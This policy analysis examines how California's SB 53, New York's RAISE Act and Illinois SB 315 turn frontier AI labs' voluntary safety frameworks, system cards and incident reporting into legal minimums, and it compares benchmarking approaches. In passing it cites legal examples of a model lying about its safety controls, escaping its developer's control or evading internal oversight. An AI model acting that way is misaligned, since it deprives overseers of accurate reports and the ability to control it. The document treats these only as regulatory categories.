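# Writing Safety-Focused AI Labs' Own Practices into Law as the Legal Minimum

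## The practices, the laws and the argument in outline

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have approved laws on the catastrophic harm that such models might cause, and members of Congress have drafted federal ones. Broadly, the laws require large developers to publish their plans for managing the danger, assess the risks of their models, and notify the state when something goes badly wrong. Companies were already doing much of this voluntarily. Supporters of the laws deliberately took practices that a safety-focused lab already followed and made them the legal minimum for every developer of comparable size, which left opponents less room to call the duties unworkable.

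The clearest case is California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, which describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first published one in September 2023. A safety-focused lab is a frontier developer that presents preventing catastrophic harm as central to its purpose, and people who use the term usually have Anthropic in mind. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on September 8, 2025, three weeks before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it, saying that its requirements "would formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other frontier developers already followed. It listed Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as rivals that had adopted similar approaches while competing hard. In the press release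 *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, the office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, likewise said that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments".

Outsiders could not easily tell how closely the companies followed these practices. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* is more guarded than the company or the senator, and describes much of the law as codifying what major companies "already claim to follow". Anthropic had acknowledged in *The case for targeted regulation*, published after an earlier California bill failed, that the public and lawmakers had no way to verify whether any company adhered to its own framework. SB 53 adds civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

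### What the companies already did

Safety frameworks tend to have an if-then structure. The developer tests its models for particular dangerous capabilities, and if a model shows one, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic (2023) announced the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), with ascending AI Safety Levels modeled loosely on the American government's biosafety standards for dangerous biological materials. Level 2 covered the models of that year, which could give some instructions on bioweapons, but these were not yet useful because they were too unreliable or too similar to what a search engine could find. Level 3 would begin when a model substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed a low level of autonomy. Anthropic promised unusually strong security for such models, and promised not to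 deploy them if expert red-teamers, people who attack a system on purpose to find its failures, could show any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse.

A system card is a report that a developer releases with a model. It describes what that model can do, which tests the developer ran and which safeguards it applied, whereas a framework sets out the company's standing procedure. SB 53 requires a similar document, called a "transparency report", before a developer deploys a powerful new model.

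An incident report notifies the government after something has gone wrong. Under SB 53, the developer has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. Wiener's office gives as examples a major cyberattack, a chemical or biological threat that a model made possible, and a loss of control over a model. It also includes cases where a developer, during routine testing, catches a model lying about how well its safety controls are working, if the lie materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

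Incident reporting has the least basis in voluntary practice. Anthropic illustrated its claim about existing practices with the RSP and system cards, but gave no example of a company already reporting incidents to a government. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine sets of rules in *Toward a Federal Framework*. It found incident reporting in most of the legislation, but not necessarily in companies' pledges or Anthropic's proposed model law. The claim that companies already do what the law requires therefore applies to only part of SB 53, though probably the central part.

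### The voluntary stage, 2023 to 2025

The practices took shape over about eighteen months. On July 21, 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments at the White House. According to AGORA's archived copy of the fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to report publicly on capabilities and limitations. A fuller text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), followed in September. Under it, each significant new model would come with a report that is very nearly a system card, covering the safety evaluations, the limits on performance, the effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

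The companies intended these commitments to last only until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. In *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*, the law firm Morrison Foerster thought the list might offer strong guidance on what future regulation would contain. Another law firm, Slaughter and May, reported in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* the objection that companies had pledged testing they would carry out anyway, without specifying what it would involve or who would do it.

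The RSP came next. The idea came from ARC Evals, a research group now called METR, and Anthropic became the first major AI company to publish such a policy, on September 19, 2023. A week later, the group set out the general scheme in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). According to the group, a good policy names the capabilities that would make further scaling unsafe, the protections needed to contain them, the tests that would give early warning, and how outsiders can check that the company keeps its word. It also commits the developer to pause if the capabilities arrive before the protections do. Anthropic's policy included such a commitment. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company called the pledge to pause or delay perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy, and said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally".

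Neither METR nor Anthropic proposed enacting these documents as they stood. METR called them a first step that concerned labs could take by themselves and a useful testbed for regulation, and it expected outsiders to seek higher standards than developers had set for themselves. Anthropic's chief executive took a similar position at the AI Safety Summit in Britain that November. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023) called RSPs a "prototype" for regulation and said he did not want Anthropic's to be "literally written into laws". He hoped governments would take the best elements from several companies and build testing and auditing regimes out of them, which would go well beyond a duty to publish.

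The practice spread in May 2024, when sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next international summit, in France. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits them to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds. Many kept the promise to publish. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who was in Paris for the summit in February 2025, counted new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42, and an updated one from Google DeepMind. By the time California's legislature voted on SB 53, its supporters could therefore cite the practices of several companies besides Anthropic.

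### The sequence of bills

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, went well beyond what companies were doing. It placed duties on developers, on operators of computing clusters and on auditors, and required that developers be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS supplies most of the dates that follow:

- September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047 and convenes a working group of academics and other experts.
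- June 2025: the group publishes the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommends transparency under the motto "trust, but verify" and endorses no particular bill. In the same month New York's legislature passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.
- September 29, 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, which comes into force on January 1, 2026.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE. The final text drops earlier provisions that would have required third-party evaluations and forbidden the deployment of high-risk models.
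- By June 2026: Illinois approves SB 315, which resembles SB 53 but makes third-party evaluation compulsory.
- June 4, 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, release a federal discussion draft. It covers much the same ground as the state laws and, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports, would suspend state legislation in the field for three years.
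- July 23, 2026: the same two members introduce the FRONTIER Act in the House.
- November 2026: a draft federal bill of Anthropic's own is circulating in Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). It includes compulsory review by outside evaluators.

CSIS concludes from the state bills that the most demanding versions failed, while the modest ones "that mirror industrial practice" became law. The pattern is real, but it rests on a handful of cases, and SB 1047 differed from SB 53 in so many ways that it is impossible to tell which difference caused it to fail. Illinois also fits the pattern only in part, because its bill included compulsory evaluation, which industry had resisted elsewhere.

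### The argument

Supporters seldom lay the reasoning out in full. Written as premises and a conclusion it runs roughly as follows:

1. At least one frontier developer already follows the practice.
2. That developer competes successfully, so the practice costs no more than a successful company can bear.
3. The law applies only to companies that are similar in the relevant respects.
4. Those companies can therefore follow the practice at a bearable cost, and the law may require it of them.

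Anthropic gave evidence for the second premise from its own experience when it called RSPs "a workable policy with which AI companies can successfully comply while remaining competitive". The third premise explains why the laws set their thresholds so carefully. SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have used more than 10^26 floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps, to train a model. Startups therefore cannot object that having to follow Anthropic's practices would ruin them, because the law's main duties do not apply to them.

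Wildeford argues more generally that regulators find it hard to write good rules in advance for a technology they understand poorly, and that a voluntary trial provides evidence that a rule will work and will not backfire. He cites the precedent of aviation, where airlines adopted safety standards through their industry associations and those standards later formed the basis of federal rules. He accepts that a law may require more than companies volunteered.

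The conclusion moves from saying that companies can bear a duty to saying that the law may impose it. Showing that a company can bear a duty answers one objection to it but doesn't show that the duty does any good. Supporters need a separate argument for that, usually one about competition. Anthropic warned in its endorsement of SB 53 that without the bill, labs with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their own safety and disclosure programs. Wildeford describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma in which every company gains if all are careful, but each has a reason to cut corners while the others are careful. Anthropic's RSP, the best-known of the companies' promises, has since become an example. Anthropic relaxed it under competitive pressure, according to the title of AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*.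 This supports the case for a law, since a voluntary practice can evidently lapse. It is also a problem for the second premise, because the part of the RSP that Anthropic relaxed was presumably one it had found burdensome.

### The worry

If legislators base legal duties on what companies already do, the law may require only what companies chose to offer. CSIS describes the most widely supported measures as the "minimum common denominator" that stakeholders could accept. It cites a rating by SaferAI in which the best company's published framework scored 34 percent for the maturity of its risk management. Requiring companies to publish a framework does not raise that score. Anthropic recognized this problem early, writing in *The case for targeted regulation* that under transparency alone "companies could simply declare very weak safety and security practices".

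In some places SB 53 requires less than companies had volunteered. At Seoul they promised to withhold a model whose risks they could not control, but SB 53 does not require this. At the White House they promised testing in part by independent experts, while SB 53 requires them only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. The law is broader than company practice in what it counts as a catastrophe. In the first RSP, Anthropic (2023) illustrated catastrophe with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so its framework duty extends to smaller disasters than those in Anthropic's examples.

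How much the worry matters depends on whether a modest law leaves room for a stronger one. A floor is a legal minimum that developers and other lawmakers may exceed, while a ceiling stops other lawmakers from requiring more. In the United States a ceiling would most likely come through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Versions of the FRONTIER Act have moved between a floor and a ceiling. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the July text would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would let more protective state laws stand.

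A legal minimum might weaken later laws, even without legally preventing stricter ones, simply because it came first and everyone treats it as normal. This possible effect is called anchoring. CSIS says a similar "lock-in effect" may explain why the New York and Massachusetts bills moved quickly toward SB 53 once California had settled on its final, less controversial text. The think tank also observes that largely the same companies took part in the debates everywhere, which could have produced similar laws without anchoring. Illinois had the same example from California but still made outside evaluation compulsory.

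## Choosing which practices to make compulsory

Legislators who want to write existing practice into law must list the candidate practices, find out which companies follow each one and how well, decide whose conduct should set the minimum, and then keep or drop each candidate. Supporters of SB 53 mostly argued that responsible labs already followed these practices. That argument doesn't settle whose conduct should set the minimum. The minimum could come from the best company, the typical company, or the least that all companies accept, and each choice produces a different law.

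### Eight candidates

Most of the candidate practices began in the voluntary stage, but a few need explaining. A risk assessment of internal use examines the dangers of a model that a company uses within its own business, perhaps months before release. Model weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, so a thief who copies the weights has the model. In a third-party evaluation, outside experts test a model or check the developer's own tests.

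The evidence on what companies did before the laws comes mainly from two studies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept their promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 published frameworks. The entries for the laws mostly follow CSIS, with a dash where its discussion does not settle the point. The last column covers the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily sign to show that they meet the EU AI Act's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models.

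| Practice | Before the laws | Anthropic's July 2025 proposal | SB 53 | RAISE Act, final text | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | 12 companies; six others promised one at Seoul and did not publish | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Goes to the EU AI Office; public summary only where needed |
| System card | Common, but uneven in content | Yes | Yes, as a "transparency report" | Disclosures close to SB 53's | Disclosures close to SB 53's | Report to the EU AI Office |
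| Risk assessment of internal use | Patchy | Not listed | Yes | — | — | Yes |
| Incident reporting | No settled practice | Not listed | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Two to 15 days, by severity |
| Whistleblower protection | Strong in four of 12 frameworks | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Basic measures, given as examples |
| Security of model weights | Public evidence for five of 16 companies | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
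| Third-party evaluation | Some, at the company's discretion | Not listed | Disclose whether used | Disclose whether used | Required | Required, with exceptions |
| Promise to withhold or pause a dangerous model | Promised at Seoul | Not listed | No | No | — | Yes |

CSIS counts publishing the framework among the duties common to all nine sets of rules it compared, which somewhat overstates the EU's requirement. According to Stelling and colleagues, companies give their frameworks to the EU AI Office under the Code. The Code's text calls for a public summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The Code's entries on internal use and on withholding a model are also based on its text, which allows signatories to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

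Evidence on internal use is the thinnest. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, credits Google DeepMind with adding internal deployment to its framework. It recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use "rather than after". This suggests that leading companies were still developing the practice when California wrote it into law.

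Anthropic's own proposal contains only three of the eight practices: a public framework, system cards and whistleblower protection. Anthropic summarized the proposal in December 2025, when it announced the Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF), the document it wrote to meet SB 53. It also asked for flexible standards and for the law to cover only the largest developers. CSIS found it surprising that the proposal left out the security of model weights, given how valuable the weights are to a developer. Anthropic does protect its weights, and the FCF describes how, along with how the company responds to safety incidents. Copying the proposal into law would therefore have left out practices Anthropic already follows and produced a weaker law than SB 53.

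Anthropic kept its list short because it thought rigid government standards would be "especially counterproductive" when evaluation methods become outdated within months, according to Axios' *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework* (2025). This is a good argument against naming particular tests in a statute, but a weak one against incident reporting, since a duty to notify the government does not depend on any evaluation method. Anthropic was more demanding than California about which companies to cover. Axios reports that it suggested a revenue threshold such as $100 million a year, whereas SB 53 sets the threshold at $500 million.

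A lab's list can also go out of date. Anthropic's later document, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, notes that several states have passed transparency laws with the company's support, but argues that transparency alone "is no longer sufficient". A legislature would therefore have been wrong to treat the July 2025 proposal as the most that industry could accept.

### Having a practice and doing it well

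Anthropic's marks in recent assessments vary widely. Wang and colleagues found public evidence that it had met 80 percent of their indicators for the White House commitments. Stelling and colleagues gave its framework a score of 34 percent, and the Future of Life Institute gave the company a C+. These results are compatible because each assessment measures a different thing against a different standard.

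Wang and colleagues checked whether companies had kept the eight commitments they made to the White House. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the full team settled the rest. The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13 percent.

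A practice can exist largely in form. All 16 companies received credit for joining a forum to share safety information, because all of them belonged to a consortium of the US AI Safety Institute, but the researchers found only seven whose forum shared information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the institute access to their models for testing. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which the researchers note the market encourages anyway. OpenAI ranked first but did not earn the point for reporting limitations.

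Some of the worst results were for the security of model weights. Eleven companies scored zero, and the best three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) met two of the three indicators. The paper gives the average as both 17 percent and 22.9 percent, but only the lower figure is possible, because with 11 companies at zero and no other company above two-thirds, the average cannot exceed 21 percent. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company might guard its weights carefully but publish little about how it does so, since a detailed description could help an attacker. Some of the companies also do little model development, so the commitment was not well suited to them.

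The much lower scores from Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, reflect a harder standard. They drew up 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and applied them to the 12 companies that had published a framework after the Seoul summit. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups:

- risk identification, including a search for dangers that nobody has yet listed
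- risk analysis and evaluation, including how much risk the company will accept and what measurements would trigger action
- risk treatment, meaning the safeguards and the checks that they still work
- risk governance, meaning who decides, who may object and who audits

A framework scores zero on a criterion it does not mention and 100 on one it fulfills to the highest standard. "We may consider" earns less than "we will". One researcher initially scored three of the groups, another scored the fourth, and two more reviewed the results for consistency. The median framework scored 18 percent, and no company reached 50 percent in any group.

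The frameworks score low largely because they are vague. Most companies set thresholds in terms such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift is meaningful. No framework expresses acceptable risk as a combination of probability and severity. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk is zero, and seven of the 12 companies score zero on internal audit. Under a statute that required only a published framework, all 12 companies would count as having the practice.

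Stelling and colleagues graded what companies wrote, and they acknowledge that the companies' conduct may be better or worse. They give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (another name for a system card), although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. They also graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

The Future of Life Institute assesses a wider range of company practices. The July 2026 edition of its assessment covers nine companies and 37 indicators, including benchmark results, outside testing, whistleblowing records and positions on legislation. Its staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each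 got a C, Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades depend partly on the experts' discretion, because each expert decided how to weigh the indicators. Companies also get credit on one indicator simply for answering the survey, and the institute says it cannot independently verify what they report.

Company rankings also depend on the scoring method. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind for its framework, 21 percent to 20, because its document describes threats and monitoring in firmer terms. Google DeepMind is well ahead of Meta in the Future of Life Institute's index. A legislature that wanted to copy "the leading companies" would get a different list depending on whether it graded documents or behavior.

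### Whose conduct sets the minimum

Stelling and colleagues note that other companies find it harder to call a measure impractical when the best performer is the benchmark. But the best performer may have money or staff that others lack. It may also make fewer voluntary promises if each new one is likely to become a legal duty.

A benchmark of common practice would set the legal minimum at what the typical company already does. This is easier to defend as fair, and only companies that do less would have to change. Based on the framework scores, the minimum would be 18 percent, roughly half of Anthropic's score.

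The least demanding benchmark is what every company already does. Under that benchmark, legislators could not even require developers to publish a framework, because some had not done so. Six companies that made the Seoul promise, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, had published no framework, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the promise nor published one. Cohere's score of 8 percent, the lowest in the study, therefore overstates the minimum, since the study covers only companies that published something. SB 53 goes beyond universal practice by requiring a published framework. Its requirements for the framework's quality are much closer to the weakest current practice, because it lets each developer set its own thresholds and safeguards.

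American environmental law has a more demanding way to base a legal minimum on existing conduct. Under section 112 of the Clean Air Act, which Congress rewrote in 1990, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sorts plants that emit toxic air pollutants into categories and sets emission standards for each. The standard for existing plants must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12 percent of plants for which the agency has emissions data. In a category with fewer than 30 plants, the EPA uses the best five. New plants must do at least as well as the best-controlled similar plant. The EPA does not consider cost when it sets these minimums, but it does when it decides whether to require more.

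The reasoning behind the Clean Air Act resembles the case for SB 53. Lawmakers answer the objection that a rule can't be met by pointing to companies that already meet it. But the Clean Air Act bases its standards only on an industry's leaders, so most of the industry has to catch up with them.

Courts have gone further and refused to treat an industry's habits as the limit of what the law may expect. *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals case, concerned two tugs that lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey in 1928. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their masters missed weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owners liable, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A suitable receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable, and in his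 view courts should decide what care required.

Hand's argument depends on the precaution being available, and some AI safety practices are more available than others. Stelling and colleagues calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best provision that any company had adopted on each criterion. The ceiling is 54 percent overall. For governance it is 75 percent, while the median score is 20 percent. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so AI companies that lack them are much like the tug owners who didn't carry radios. For risk analysis the ceiling is only 39 percent. The researchers suggest that good methods of risk analysis may not exist yet, in which case a legislature cannot simply order companies to adopt them.

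### The best-five rule applied to safety frameworks

The SaferAI scores allow a rough trial of the Clean Air Act's method. Twelve companies is fewer than 30, so the rule for small categories applies. The five best overall scores are Anthropic's 34 percent, OpenAI's 33, G42's 24, Meta's 21 and Google DeepMind's 20:

(34 + 33 + 24 + 21 + 20) ÷ 5 = 26.4 percent

A minimum set at the average score of five of the companies would be more than three times the lowest score, 8 percent, and about eight points below the highest. Only Anthropic and OpenAI score above it, so the other ten of the 12 companies would have to improve, including three of the five used to calculate the average. Such a rule would be much stricter than common practice, but it would require less than two competing companies already have on paper.

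The result does not depend much on which companies are in the group. G42's inclusion is doubtful, partly because SaferAI helped write its framework. Replacing G42 with the next company, which scores 18 percent, lowers the average only to 25.2 percent.

Choosing the leaders separately for each of the four groups of criteria has a slightly larger effect. Microsoft, for example, is among the best five for governance and risk treatment but near the bottom for risk identification. The leaders average 25 percent for identification, 23.6 for analysis, 31.6 for treatment and 34 for governance, or about 28.6 percent overall. Taking the best provision on every criterion gives the peer ceiling of 54 percent. A drafter who picks the best practices one at a time can therefore write a much stronger law than one who picks a model company, though no company has yet shown that it can follow all of those practices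 at once. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the company with the best score is outside the five that lead in model capabilities. Stelling and colleagues warn that such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

An average of this kind has serious limits as a legal standard. Emissions are measured in physical units, so a lower figure means less pollution in the air, but nobody knows how much safer a company becomes when its framework score rises from 18 percent to 26. Two companies could also score 26 percent with quite different gaps in their practices. xAI scores 21 percent on risk analysis and 5 percent on risk treatment, and analysis doesn't make up for missing safeguards. A statute would have to name the required practices instead of setting a target score.

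A minimum based on the average also cannot include a duty that no company has taken on. All 12 companies scored zero for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. The average is almost as low for looking for unknown kinds of risk, where no company scored above 10 percent. Only the reasoning in *The T.J. Hooper* would support requiring either practice.

Companies could also influence the benchmark. A developer can quickly weaken its published framework, which would lower an average of published frameworks. Plants cannot easily agree to pollute more to keep their standard low, because the extra pollution would be measurable and perhaps illegal. The danger is greater when the law covers few companies. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted only two developers, xAI and OpenAI, with models above SB 53's computing threshold in May 2026. Anthropic's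 publication of a compliance framework suggests that the real number is higher, but it is still small enough for each company's choices to matter.

### Keeping or dropping each practice

At the final step, legislators have to consider not only what companies already do but also whether an official could check compliance and whether a legal duty would change anything. A duty to report a model's capabilities, for instance, might change little, because every company in the White House study already reported them and had commercial reasons to. The main argument for such a duty is that companies could not later stop reporting, as Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* argues.

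Published frameworks and system cards pass these tests most easily, because many companies produce them and anyone can see whether they exist. The weakness of these documents is their content. Wang and colleagues found the White House text so vague that they had to invent their own criteria, and they recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and what evidence would show that it had been met. They also advise policymakers to fit each commitment to the kind of company it covers. SB 53 partly does this by limiting its main duties to large developers.

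Incident reporting is suitable to make compulsory, despite its weak basis in voluntary practice. Legislators could use rules in other fields as evidence that it is feasible. CSIS notes that the 72-hour period in SB 1047, which RAISE also adopted, already appears in rules on data breaches and attacks on critical infrastructure. Whistleblower protection has a similar advantage, since employers in other fields have been subject to it for years. CSIS calls it highly effective and cheap, and says New York missed an opportunity by leaving it out of RAISE.

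The main difficulty with requiring companies to secure their model weights is checking whether they do. Legislators in all three states included this requirement, although outsiders could find little public evidence that most companies secured their weights well. A public description general enough to be of little use to attackers is also of little use to other readers, and a confidential inspection would reveal more.

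Only Illinois made third-party evaluation compulsory. When California and New York dropped the idea, there was little evidence that companies were adopting it voluntarily. No framework scored above 25 percent for letting outsiders vet or contribute to its evaluation methods, and the outside testing that companies described was usually discretionary. In 2026, however, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the AI Safety Institute) test models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI had done earlier. A legislature surveying common practice today would find more support for outside testing than California did in 2025.

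CSIS objects that the Illinois law places duties on the evaluators themselves, with possible penalties, and that many evaluators are small groups of independent researchers who might leave the field as a result. The EU Code deals with the shortage of evaluators by excusing a company from using one if it cannot find a suitable evaluator or if its model is similar to one already considered safe.

The Seoul promise to withhold a dangerous model is the clearest example of a voluntary practice that American legislators did not make compulsory. Anthropic acted consistently with that promise in April 2026, when it limited its Mythos model to vetted organizations because of the model's ability to find security vulnerabilities. CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled that decision, and that another company might have chosen differently. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic,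 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally.

CSIS attributes the omission partly to industry opposition, but a duty not to release models that are too dangerous would also be hard to write. The law would have to specify how much danger is too much, and every framework that Stelling and colleagues examined scored below 25 percent on defining that threshold. Legislators could have copied the companies' promise, but they would have had to set the threshold themselves.

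## Turning a published safety framework into a legal duty

California's SB 53 requires every large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The statute lists the subjects the framework must cover but leaves nearly everything else to the company, including where to set the danger threshold.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the act, which opens with findings that help explain this design. In finding (l), the Legislature states that major developers have "already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks" and calls this an industry best practice. It adds that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public, and concludes that reporting must become mandatory, standardized and objective. The Legislature did not find that the companies' safeguards were too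 weak, and the clauses that follow do little to strengthen them directly.

### Which companies the law covers

SB 53 defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is a company that has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or has started training one and intends to use that many. The total includes the original training run and any later adjustment of the model through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer must also have had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. A small laboratory owned by a big corporation can therefore count as large.

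Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must publish a framework and summarize their risk assessments. The civil penalties also apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that ignored its reporting duties would break the law but not risk these fines.

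The two limits restrict the main duties to companies that resemble Anthropic in size and business, though not necessarily in conduct. For example, CSIS counts xAI as above the computing threshold, but xAI failed the Future of Life Institute's assessment.

Computing power is a doubtful measure of danger because a company that finds a more efficient training method may build an equally capable model and stay below the threshold. A company can also train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. The Legislature accepted part of this objection when it acknowledged in finding (n) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may require more legislation.

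Outsiders also have trouble checking which models exceed the threshold, because SB 53 does not require developers to publish the figure. CSIS had to rely on estimates. State officials must review the definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that the law covers a company.

The revenue test leaves a different gap, because a research company with billions of dollars from investors but little to sell could train a model above the computing threshold without having to publish a framework. *California's SB 53*, a guide from the data policy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it, applied instead to developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing power. That test would have covered a rich company with no revenue. SB 53 also leaves out a company that uses little computing power to adapt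 someone else's powerful model, even if the changes remove its safeguards, because the definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing power the company itself used.

### What the framework must contain

Section 22757.12, the core of the act, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. A company that published a framework but never put it into practice would violate the section, and so would a company that followed a good framework but kept it private. The document must describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

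1. incorporating national and international standards and the best practices on which the industry agrees
2. defining thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and assessing whether a model has reached them
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses one extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
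6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. setting up internal governance to make sure that staff carry out these processes
10. managing the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight

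The list closely matches what the better voluntary frameworks already contained, and its main addition is internal use. However, a company only has to describe its approach, and that approach can be weak. On the fifth subject, for instance, a company could apparently write that it invites outside evaluators when it sees fit.

The law is strictest about the kind of harm companies must consider. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion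 or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition leaves out harm from information that a person could find elsewhere in a substantially similar form.

This sets how severe the harm must be but gives no number for its probability. One company could treat a one-in-a-thousand chance of such an incident as unacceptable while another accepted it, and both could have valid frameworks. Most of the rest of the section likewise settles some matters in law and leaves others to the company.

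| Subject | The law fixes | The company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | The kinds and severity of harm | How much probability of that harm is acceptable |
| Capability thresholds | A description of how the company defines and assesses them | Where they lie, and whether there are several tiers |
| Safeguards | A description, which the company must then follow | Which safeguards to use and how strong to make them |
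| Release of a model | A description of the review that precedes it | Whether to release the model |
| Outside evaluators | A description of their role, and disclosure of their involvement with each model | Whether to use them, and for what |
| Security of model weights | A description of the company's practices | How capable a thief the practices must stop |
| Internal use | Summaries of risk assessments for the state | How to assess the risk |

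Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, see regulators converging on the if-then safety framework, which they find in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice. The three share this structure but differ in how much they require. Under the EU Code, a company should define tiers of risk by measurable capabilities, and at least one tier should lie beyond what current models can do. The company must also estimate when it might build a model that passes the highest tier. California allows tiers but doesn't require them, and it doesn't require thresholds to be measurable. New York requires a company to describe its evaluations "in detail", which at least gives officials a reason to object to a vague document.

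### Reports, false statements and penalties

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

The transparency report, which is due before or at the time of deployment, concerns a particular model. The part that every frontier developer must publish is simple:

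- the company's website, and a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date, its languages and the types of output it supports
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use

A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to fulfill its framework. Future of Privacy Forum notes that the final bill dropped some more demanding disclosure requirements, including those about testing.

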